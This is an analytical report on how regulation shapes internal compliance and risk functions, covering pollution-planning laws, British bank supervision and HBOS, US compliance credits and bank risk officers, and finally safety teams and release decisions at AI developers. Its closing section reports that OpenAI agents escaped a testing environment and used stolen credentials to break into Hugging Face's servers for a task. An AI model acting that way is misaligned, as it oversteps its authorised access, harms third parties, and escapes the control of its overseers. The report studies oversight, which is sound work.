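|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidelines may be enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Action, with enough openness to see what the firm found |
| No | No | Planning and action |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. In the third case, forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The average value of planning to the firm falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000. The firm stops looking, and the public loses even the improvements the firm would have made for its own benefit. An AI developer that had to fix every dangerous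 ability its tests revealed would have the same reason to test less, unless the law also required the tests and somebody could judge how thorough they were.

Judging a firm's analysis is difficult even for a regulator with plenty of inspectors. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant when it began requiring the hazard plans described earlier. Many inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis.

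Salmonella in meat and poultry nevertheless fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Even poor plans may have helped, but the department introduced numerical standards for Salmonella along with the plans, so a prescriptive rule may have caused much of the improvement.

### Did the planning laws reduce pollution?

Massachusetts reported that its plants used 41% less toxic material in 1999 than in 1990, and that toxic emissions fell by 87%. It credited the planning law with at least part of these reductions. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law. If those states are otherwise similar, the law can explain at most any further drop in Massachusetts.

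Losses in the chemical industry are similarly hard to interpret. Damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal rules on planning for chemical accidents dates only from 1992.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in 14 states with planning laws with those elsewhere. Plants under planning laws reduced their total toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of treating or disposing of it later. Source reduction is the purpose of the plans, so this second finding makes it more likely that the plans contributed to the larger reductions.

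Bennear's results are the strongest evidence here that requiring firms to plan can change what they do. But the results could partly reflect other features of the states that pass such laws. Voters who want less pollution may also elect officials who inspect more often, and local managers may respond to the same public opinion.

Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring may push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that traces its chemicals carefully for the first time may discover releases it had missed, which would make the law look less effective than it was. A plant that wants to please the regulator may choose an estimation method that makes its releases look smaller.

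Bennear compared plants that had a planning duty with plants that didn't, and both groups also had to obey ordinary pollution law. Her study therefore supports adding a duty to plan. But even if the planning laws caused the whole difference between the groups, the study can't show that such a duty works better than a detailed rule.

Detailed rules can work well. Gray and Shadbegian examined the EPA's 1998 Cluster Rule, which set air and water pollution standards for pulp and paper mills. Using data on about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009, they found that releases of chloroform, a toxic by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, fell by almost exactly the 99% the EPA had predicted. Reductions in toxic air pollution were smaller than predicted and not always statistically significant.

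The chloroform result fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory. Mills bleached pulp in similar ways, engineers already knew how to replace the chlorine, and inspectors could measure the outcome. Comparing the 99% figure with Bennear's findings would be unfair, because the plants she studied made all kinds of products and released many different chemicals. Still, a legislature facing a problem like chloroform would have had little reason to ask each mill for a plan.

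### Firms that promised to police themselves

The EPA has also encouraged firms to find their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that discovers a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid much of the usual penalty. The firm must also take steps to prevent the violation from recurring, so a firm that uses the policy is in effect promising to monitor its own compliance.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and much less likely if they had a poor compliance record. This gives legislatures less reason to hope that self-regulation will reform the worst firms, and it adds to the doubts about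 generalising from the leading companies in the privacy interviews.

Plants were less likely to keep their promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, whereas surveillance had the opposite effect. Short and Toffel think that regulators can strengthen or undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply, and a direct threat may lead a firm to treat its commitment as a way to avoid punishment. Threats may also attract different plants, because managers who volunteer have probably already decided to improve, while those who sign up after a warning may only want to avoid the regulator's attention.

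Threats can be useful even if they lower the rate of follow-through, because more plants may make the promise. Suppose that without threats, 20 plants out of 200 promise to police themselves and 16 do. With threats, 100 promise and 50 do. The share that keeps the promise falls from 80% to 50%, but about three times as many plants police themselves. A regulator deciding whether to issue threats would need to know both the share and the number of plants that keep the promise.

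These findings complicate the economic model of legal uncertainty discussed earlier, which treats enforcement as a single expected penalty. Frequent inspections and a threatening letter could raise that penalty by the same amount, yet they seem to have different effects on whether a plant keeps its promise. Short and Toffel consider self-regulation useful for firms that already want to comply, but not a replacement for traditional enforcement.

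### Pulp mills that went beyond the law

The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan admired treated the law as a minimum. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied the same attitude among factory managers in *Shades of Green* (2003). They compared 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the US states of Washington and Georgia, using interviews and data on each mill's pollution.

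Stricter regulation over the previous three decades, together with political pressure, had brought large improvements. The mills had become more alike, and most did better than the law required in several ways. Differences in regulation didn't explain why some mills still performed better than others. The researchers attributed the remaining variation in performance mainly to managers' attitudes and to pressure from neighbours and environmental groups. They called the second influence a mill's "social licence", meaning the local acceptance it needs to operate without constant opposition.

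The researchers sorted managers into types, ranging from "environmental laggards", who resist regulation, to "true believers", who regard environmental protection as both right and good for business. Two mills under the same permit might respond differently to a new way of cutting pollution because one manager saw it as an opportunity and the other as a cost. Economic pressure limited all the managers, since even committed ones had trouble justifying very expensive projects that the law didn't require.

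The mills operated in five jurisdictions with different approaches to regulation, but those approaches explained little of the remaining variation. This is some evidence against the claim that vague law makes firms ambitious, though a sample of 14 mills is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also judged attitudes largely from what managers said and did, so they may have rated managers more favourably when they knew that a mill was clean.

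Social pressure also depends on the industry. A pulp mill is large, often smells, and can't easily move away from its neighbours. When the same three researchers later studied small American trucking companies, they found that social pressure was weak and that competition left owners little money for cleaner engines. Like pulp mills, frontier AI developers are few and conspicuous, but a badly tested model, unlike a mill's smell, isn't obvious to people living nearby.

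Strict enforcement of exact limits can also lead firms to do more than the law demands. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. Many mills that already discharged less than the law allowed cut their pollution further when regulators fined a mill, even a different one.

One reason is that a mill can't control its discharges perfectly, so it keeps a safety margin and widens it when a fine becomes more likely. The earlier firm facing a vague standard does the same, but its uncertainty comes from the law, while the mill's comes from its own equipment. An AI developer under the imaginary 5% ceiling on cyberattack tasks might aim for 3% if its test scores varied and the regulator was strict. Performance beyond the legal minimum is therefore weak evidence that a law was vague.

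### Management systems and the people who run them

Many firms now organise this work through a compliance management system, a set of procedures for identifying legal duties, assigning responsibility for them, checking performance and correcting failures. Environmental versions often follow the international standard ISO 14001, and an outside auditor can certify that they meet it. Some regulators encourage or require such systems.

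Coglianese and Nash complained in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that few researchers had tested such methods and that hardly anybody had brought the results together. In *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), they reviewed evidence from environmental protection and other fields. They found that firms with certain kinds of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but that the effects were modest. In their view, large organisations also need suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and good information technology. Their point about managers agrees with the pulp-mill researchers' conclusion.

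Even the modest effects may overstate what the systems achieve, because careful firms are more likely to adopt one voluntarily. A law that forced careless firms to adopt the same system might produce only paperwork, another case of symbolic compliance. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible rules in general as marginal and sometimes only potential, and ask whether they justify using such rules more widely.

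None of this research measured the strength of an internal environmental function in the sense used for AI safety teams. Bennear measured pollution and source reduction, and Short and Toffel measured whether plants kept their commitments. Neither study tracked the environmental manager's budget, rank, or record of stopping projects. The pulp-mill study came closest because it looked inside the firms, but it rated the attitudes of managers in general. A mill with a committed general manager might do very well with a weak environmental department, because the department wouldn't need to overrule that manager.

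Pollution could therefore have fallen without any change in who held power inside the plant. A Massachusetts factory might hire a consultant for three weeks, learn that it was wasting solvent, and replace a leaking tank. Pollution would fall, but the environmental department would be no larger or more senior. Another factory might appoint a senior environmental director who spent two years fighting for a new process and lost. The appointment would not reduce pollution, even though the planning law had strengthened the factory's internal function.

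Coglianese and Lazer suggest that where a law only requires firms to plan, a regulator might judge a firm's effort partly by whether it hired people with particular training. This is a reasonable way to inspect a plan, but they did not test whether planning laws led to such hiring. Researchers could have tested this with Bennear's design if they had recorded the number, seniority and reporting lines of environmental staff at the same plants before and after the laws took effect.

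## What did banks and their regulators learn about broad principles and risk officers?

Researchers have measured the rank and independence of banks' risk officers and compared them with the banks' losses. None of the environmental studies did this for environmental managers. Britain's bank regulators relied heavily on open-ended principles before the 2008 financial crisis, and the United States required large banks to have risk officers after it.

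### Principles in Britain before the crisis

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013. Its rulebook centred on eleven Principles for Businesses, which told firms, for example, to treat their customers fairly. From early 2006 the FSA relied more on these principles and less on detailed rules. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2010), lists the FSA's reasons. Detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling unsuitable products to the public, and they didn't adapt well to changing markets. Senior managers and small firms found them bewildering. Firms could also obey the letter of a long rulebook and miss its purpose, much as Merton had warned.

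Businesses welcomed the plan to scrap large parts of the rulebook, according to the trade publication Compliance Week, though sceptics thought the benefits might be illusory. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel, which represents regulated firms, said its 2006 survey showed that the industry wanted more clarity about what the FSA expected.

British firms always had to follow detailed rules as well as principles. The FSA still had several thousand pages of rules, and European law limited how many it could remove. When it cut its money laundering rules to two pages, firms relied on an industry group's guidance, which kept much of the detail.

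The FSA also enforced its principles differently in different markets. Under its Treating Customers Fairly programme, which rested almost entirely on one principle, firms that sold to the public had to produce evidence that they achieved six outcomes. They had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff, and to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage from product design onwards. Yet the FSA didn't think it should question a large bank's business strategy. Black attributes the contrast mostly to politics. Members of the public vote, and firms that serve them can't easily move abroad, whereas London was competing with New York for the big banks' international business.

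Comparing the two markets is useful because the same regulator used similarly broad wording in both. Black suggests that the FSA may have run into trouble because it was not principles-based enough, since it never supervised the banks' finances as closely as it supervised retail sales. But we don't know whether the closer supervision of retail sales strengthened compliance teams. In an earlier paper, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), Black noted that nobody had yet studied in detail how firms carried out the programme. She reported anecdotes of an "arms race" in which firms bought ever more expensive compliance models from consultants, which may have done little to give their own staff more influence.

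### How HBOS failed

HBOS was a large British bank formed in 2001, when the mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. On 1 October 2008 it was nearly unable to pay its debts and turned to the Bank of England for emergency loans. Lloyds TSB had already agreed to take it over.

The official account is *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA. Between 2004 and the crisis, HBOS's lending grew by about 10% a year and its customers' deposits by about 5%. It filled the gap by borrowing from financial markets, where its debts rose from £187 billion at the end of 2004 to £282 billion at the end of 2007. Much of the new lending went into commercial property. When property prices fell and markets stopped lending, the bank had only £1 of shareholders' money for every £30 of assets.

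HBOS had a risk department, internal auditors and risk committees, but they did little to slow its growth. The corporate lending division treated risk management as a constraint on business. Changes in staff and structure weakened the group's central risk department. There was also some evidence that auditors would raise a unit's rating because its managers promised to do better. Only one of the twelve outside directors who served during these years had a banking background, and he joined in May 2007.

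The FSA knew about many of these weaknesses. In 2004 it commissioned the accounting firm PwC to write an independent report on HBOS's risk management. From late 2005, however, its supervisors judged that the bank had good controls and an "open and cooperative" attitude. They took several items off the list of problems the bank had to fix, and relied on the bank's managers and control staff to confirm that the work was done. The FSA also offered a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision for firms that cooperated and had effective controls.

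An FSA supervisor who trusted a bank's risk department had less reason to check the bank directly, so if the department was weak, nobody was checking properly. The FSA's approach depended on firms having strong internal functions, but the FSA tended to assume that these existed and did little to test them.

HBOS is better evidence about enforcement than about wording. The FCA and PRA thought the FSA's general approach, including its use of principles, was sound, but that a tight budget, faith in a stable economy and political pressure had undermined it. In 2005 the finance minister, Gordon Brown, had promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Precise rules failed too. HBOS's minimum capital requirement was a number, and the FCA and PRA found no evidence that the bank had ever breached it. The bank's own standard for cash and easily sold assets was much stricter than the regulator's,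 but still inadequate. A more detailed rulebook with the same limits and supervisors would probably not have saved HBOS.

### The dismissal of Paul Moore

Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS from 2002 to 2005, was responsible for making sure the bank obeyed the FSA. According to his 2009 memorandum to Parliament, reposted in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*, he reported to the chief financial officer. He was also the bank's "approved person" for compliance and for preventing money laundering, roles the FSA required the bank to fill with someone the regulator had approved.

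Moore says he warned the board in July 2004 that the bank was "going too fast" and endangering its customers and financial stability. He lost his job within a year. In evidence quoted by StrategicRisk, he later compared his work to being in "a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker".

HBOS disputes Moore's account of why he left. The journalist Ian Fraser reports that James Crosby, then chief executive, told a parliamentary commission that the bank had not removed Moore for being "a source of challenge". The accounting firm KPMG investigated in 2005 and also concluded that Moore had not lost his post for doing his job too robustly. But KPMG was the bank's own auditor, so it was not an ideal judge of the dispute.

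The risk department was weak whichever side of that dispute is right. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, the FSA had known of problems with HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, and in December 2004 it found that the central risk department still lacked the influence it needed over the business. Crosby sat on the FSA's board for much of this period while he ran HBOS. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he used that position to influence how the FSA supervised his bank.

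Moore was mainly responsible for compliance with FSA rules, while HBOS failed because of bad loans and unstable borrowing. A board that had accepted everything he said about sales might still have lent too much to property developers. But his case shows that a compulsory post may give its holder little protection. The FSA had to approve the person in the job, but the bank could still remove him and choose his successor.

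### What principles require of a regulator

In a 2008 paper, published as the crisis was unfolding, Black questioned whether principles would strengthen compliance teams. She agreed that principles call for more judgement, which can give compliance staff a larger role. But she thought this would probably happen only where those staff were already strong. Elsewhere, the extra decisions could overload them. She cited a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said their board's incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

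She also argued that a detailed rule can give a compliance officer more power than a principle. Suppose a manager wants to block a fire exit with stock. An officer who can point to a rule on the width of exits wins the argument. If the law requires only a safe system of work, the manager can reply that a second exit and a good alarm are safe enough. Her argument contradicts the resource dependence theory behind the privacy claim, in which uncertainty gives the interpreter bargaining power. The two accounts may apply to different firms. An officer whom executives already respect can gain from having more to interpret, while one they would rather ignore may need a rule that leaves no room for interpretation.

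A regulator faces the same problem with firms, because it can enforce a principle only if they broadly accept its right to say what the principle means. That takes experienced supervisors who can defend a judgement, and political support when a firm complains that the regulator is inventing new requirements after the event. Firms stop taking the principles seriously if the regulator never punishes anybody, but if it punishes every mistake, they demand precise instructions and treat any guidance as a rule. The principles then become a detailed code in practice.

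Principles therefore depend on trust. Firms have to trust the regulator to be predictable, and the regulator has to trust firms to pursue the purpose of the law. Black called it a paradox that principles can help build this trust but can't work without some of it to begin with. After the crisis that trust was gone, and the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

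The FSA kept the eleven principles in its rulebook but changed how it supervised large banks. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to examine whether the banks' plans made economic sense. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews with candidates for influential posts and rejected 25. It also raised fines and pursued more senior individuals. If risk departments gained influence in those years, vaguer wording can't be the reason, because the principles hadn't changed. The crisis itself could be the reason, since every bank had just seen the damage uncontrolled risk could do.

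Black reviewed research on what makes internal compliance effective and found that the form of the rules hardly came up. She took this to mean that neither principles nor detailed rules would by themselves make a compliance team strong or weak, which is a particular problem for the claim about vague law.

### Making named managers responsible

Few of HBOS's leaders faced penalties. In 2012 the FSA banned Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending, from senior banking jobs and fined him £500,000. He was the only executive on the board punished this way (Littleton Chambers, 2020). According to the blog post *UK: PRA/FCA review into the failure of HBOS plc* (2015), Andrew Green QC, a barrister who reviewed the FSA's decisions, concluded that the FSA should have investigated more widely. A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that senior bankers could escape blame by pleading ignorance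 or pointing to a collective decision.

The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, was meant to make this harder. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is in charge of what. The regulators must approve each senior manager in advance, including the chief risk officer and the head of compliance. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that idea before the regime began.

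The regime mandates roles and specifies exactly who is responsible, but it largely leaves open what their duty to take "reasonable" steps requires. Under the earlier model of uncertain legal standards, this should lead managers to take extra care if they expect a large enough personal penalty.

It could also give risk officers more influence. A manager who ignores a written warning from the chief risk officer will find it harder to argue later that he took reasonable steps. Moore's successors could use this when negotiating with the heads of business divisions. But the same manager might ask for advice by telephone to avoid leaving a record, or commission reports mainly to protect himself. To know which response was more common, we would need to compare what happened to risk officers' advice before and after 2016.

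The available evaluations don't settle this. In one that the PRA published in December 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms' praise for their own conduct deserves some caution, as it did in the European survey of privacy officers. Cases against senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 over his response to an anonymous whistleblower's letter. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before a disastrous computer migration.

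Banks all joined the regime at once, so its effect on them is hard to separate from that of higher capital requirements and other reforms of the same years. Insurers followed in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. A researcher could use these dates to compare the rank and budgets of risk officers at firms already in the regime with those at firms not yet in it, although banks and insurers differ in many other ways.

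### Credit for an "effective" compliance programme

The United States has used criminal law to encourage companies to police themselves. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which took effect in November 1991, a convicted company can get a smaller fine if it had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime.

The court starts with a base fine, which depends on the offence and on the money gained or lost. It then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises or falls with the company's conduct. An effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. Lowering the score from 5 to 2 reduces the recommended fine from between one and two times the base to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base. A company with a base fine of $10 million would face $4 million to $8 million instead of $10 million to $20 million.

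The 1991 guidelines listed seven things an effective programme had to include, among them senior people in charge, staff training, monitoring and discipline. They didn't specify how much training or monitoring was enough. Amendments in 2004 added that the compliance officer must have adequate resources and direct access to the board. The guidelines are therefore a form of management-based regulation with some features of a role mandate, but a company can choose to have no programme and risk the larger fine.

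Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that this arrangement would produce compliance programmes that were mostly for show. Krawiec compares open-ended law to a contract with missing terms that have to be filled in later, when companies put the law into practice. The people with the most at stake in those terms are the companies, which want less liability, and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes. Judges and officials usually can't tell whether a programme works, so they give credit for visible features, such as a code of conduct, a hotline or a training record. Krawiec found similar rewards in environmental, employment, securities and health care law, and little evidence that the programmes reduced wrongdoing.

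Judges have hardly ever rewarded compliance programmes at sentencing, whether cosmetic or effective. A 2022 review by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction for an effective programme. But the companies that reach sentencing aren't typical. Many are small, and large companies often settle with prosecutors, who also consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to bring charges. If cosmetic programmes earn undeserved leniency, most of it probably comes from prosecutors, whose decisions the commission's figures don't cover.

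A second test is whether companies with such programmes break the law less. In a 2002 study, Marie McKendall and two colleagues compared large companies' ethics programmes with their violations of federal workplace safety law, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. That supports Krawiec, although companies with dangerous work may have had more reason to set up a programme. The environmental research on compliance systems and self-policing was more favourable, so calling internal programmes merely cosmetic seems too strong. Krawiec's doubt that courts can tell a working programme from a cosmetic one is harder to dismiss.

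### Two tests on American banks

The best statistical evidence comes from bank holding companies, the American companies that own banks. In *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent a company's risk management was. It included whether the chief risk officer was an executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. The index is close to a measure of what the first section called rank, with some information about independence, but it doesn't record how often the officer stopped a deal.

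Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen instead studied what happened when the law made these arrangements compulsory. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study first appeared in 2019 as *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, and the final version was published in 2024 as *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*.

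| | Ellul and Yerramilli | Balasubramanyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Large listed bank holding companies (74 in the 2010 version), followed from 1995 to 2010 in the final one | Bank holding companies above and below the Dodd-Frank size thresholds |
| What varied | How strong and independent risk management was | Whether the bank had a risk committee or a chief risk officer |
| Method | Linked each year's risk to the previous year's index | Compared changes at affected and unaffected banks, and compared banks close to a threshold |
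| Result | A higher index went with lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets | No evidence that either requirement changed risk |

Ellul and Yerramilli also found that companies with a high index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better shareholder returns during it. In the 2010 version of their paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they controlled for size, profits, corporate governance, the chief executive's pay incentives and permanent differences between banks. These controls make it unlikely that the result only reflects safe banks always having had better risk departments. As with the diversity committees in American workplaces, though, a change in leaders' priorities could still explain the result. For example, a board might promote its risk officer and cut property loans in the same year.

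Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the law to get around this problem, since a bank that had to appoint a risk officer because its assets passed $50 billion hadn't necessarily become more cautious. The researchers compared the change in risk at banks the law forced to act with the change at other banks. They also compared banks just above a threshold with banks just below it, since a bank with $10.1 billion of assets should otherwise resemble one with $9.9 billion.

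Their result does not prove that risk officers are useless. Dodd-Frank attached other duties to the same thresholds, including stress tests, and these could also have affected risk. A moderate effect can also be hard to detect when only some banks have to change, and many of the largest already had what the law required. Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer* gives the example of Fifth Third Bancorp, which in 2002 set up the committee that became its risk committee.

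### Officers that banks chose and officers that law imposed

A bank that chooses to appoint a powerful risk officer usually wants the advice. Its executives will tend to give the officer good information and listen to objections, because otherwise they would be wasting the salary. A bank that appoints one to satisfy a law may choose somebody who rarely objects and just hold the required meetings. The same post could therefore reduce risk at the first bank but not at the second.

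The voluntary officers might also have no effect at all, even if banks that appoint them fail less often. For example, a country might have 100 banks, half of them cautious and half bold. Cautious banks have a 2% chance of failing in a crisis and bold ones a 10% chance, whether or not they have a powerful risk officer. Forty of the cautious banks appoint one, but only ten of the bold banks do. On average, the banks with a powerful officer then have a 3.6% chance of failing, and the others an 8.4% chance. A law requiring all 100 banks to appoint one would leave the average chance of failure at 6%, though a legislator might conclude from the comparison that powerful officers cut failures by more than half.

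The choice can also work in the opposite direction, because a bank that expects trouble has more reason to create a risk committee. Committees might then be associated with greater risk even if they help. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that many large and complex banks had set up a committee before the law required it. Banks with plenty of capital to absorb losses were less likely to have done so.

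They also found that setting up a risk committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They think a committee can still be valuable, because its purpose is to help the board take the right amount of risk, which may be more than the bank was taking before. Shareholders might be happy with that, but a legislature that requires a committee to protect the public presumably wants the bank to take less risk, and the committee's members may not share that aim.

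The two statistical tests may therefore differ more because of what the researchers measured than because of whether a bank chose its risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the function had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee or an officer mattered. Both results could be right if a well-paid officer with an active committee reduces risk but merely appointing an officer doesn't.

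Law can specify some of that standing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the risk committee of a large bank holding company to report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly, receive regular reports from the chief risk officer and include a member with experience of managing risk. It is harder to write a rule that makes a chief executive listen. HBOS had a head of regulatory risk, risk control committees and an internal audit department, so it would have passed a test based only on whether they existed.

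## Who works on safety at AI developers, and what can they stop?

Like banks, AI developers have risk officers, advisory groups and board committees. HBOS had most of these and still failed, so we can't tell from a list of posts whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop a release. We also need to know what resources the people in those posts have, whom they answer to and what happens when they object.

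Much of the public evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. It gathered company documents, press reports and answers to its questionnaire up to 3 June 2026.

### Headcounts and budgets

The questionnaire asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research. Five of the nine companies replied, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported ten or more people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI named two leaders and eight teams or projects. Anthropic and Meta also named teams but didn't give their sizes, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't return the questionnaire,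 and the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

There is therefore no current public headcount for safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no public safety budget at any of the six. Even a published headcount would need careful interpretation, because companies could reasonably differ on whom to count. For example, a researcher who teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

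The closest figure to a safety budget comes from SmarterX, an AI education company, which says the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 will require about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That is a large expense, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that it would reduce profit margins. But the money pays for software, which could expand without any increase in the number of people who can question a launch.

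Evaluators also need time. Two developers told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to their model before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. The EU code recommends twenty business days, or four weeks.

The table sets out the evidence on six developers. "Company" marks a company's own statement, "outside" an outside assessment and "press" a press report.

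| Developer | Resources | Rank | Independence | Decision power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight named teams or projects, no headcount (company); monitoring costs about 20% of the computing power of the models watched (press) | Advisory group reports to leadership (company) | Board committee oversees safety (company); dismissed researchers say colleagues are afraid to speak (press) | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board can reverse (company) |
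| Anthropic | Several named teams, no headcount (company) | Dedicated executive risk officer (company) | Trust whose members have no financial stake chooses part of the board (company) | Chief executive and risk officer decide (company); unclear whether the trust has a veto (outside) |
| Google DeepMind | No teams or headcount given (outside) | No executive risk officer identified (outside) | No audit function in its framework (outside) | Unnamed "governance function" accepts the remaining risk (company) |
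| Meta | Named teams, no headcount (company) | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer (company) | Chief AI Officer oversees the safety process and approves releases (company) | Chief AI Officer approves; board's power over releases unspecified (outside) |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team (outside) | Risk owners, with no overall head identified (outside) | No audit or oversight body identified (outside) | No decision-maker identified (outside) |
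| Z.ai | Ten or more technical staff (company) | Unknown | No public whistleblower policy found (outside) | No published safety framework (outside) |

### The teams OpenAI formed and dissolved

OpenAI has the longest public record of creating safety teams and then closing them. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

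OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in October 2023 to test models for severe risks, but moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. When the leader of its AGI Readiness team left in October 2024, OpenAI closed the team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026.

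Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, and it is more than two years old.

The closures show that these teams had little independence, since management could abolish them at will. The computing promise had a similar weakness, because Leike had nobody outside management who could make OpenAI keep it. The work may still continue elsewhere after a company closes a team. OpenAI moved some members of these teams to other groups, and in 2026 it still listed Preparedness among its safety teams. Researchers who sit closer to the product may also hear about problems sooner.

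### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Before OpenAI releases a major model, staff test it for dangerous abilities and submit a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from several departments. If the model is capable enough to need special safeguards, staff report on those too. The group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept the advice, reject it, or decide without the group.

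*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores this arrangement in a comparison of twelve companies. It gives OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, the highest of the twelve, but 50% for having a body that can challenge management. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. That would give the group a veto, but the veto could be weaker in practice if executives choose the members, because they would have a strong reason to appoint people who seldom object.

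The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 but left that September, when the company made it an independent oversight body. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, the change gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so it has more relevant expertise than the HBOS board had. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general noted the committee's power to halt releases when she set out her conditions, which makes it harder for the company to remove that power quietly.

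But the committee's members are part-time, and leadership briefs them on the results of safety tests. When leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice against a release, the committee can reverse that decision only if it learns of the disagreement before launch and has enough information to side with the group. Letting the advisory group contact the committee directly would therefore help safety staff more than giving the committee a broader power that it never uses.

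### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. SmarterX reports that one reason for the pause was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

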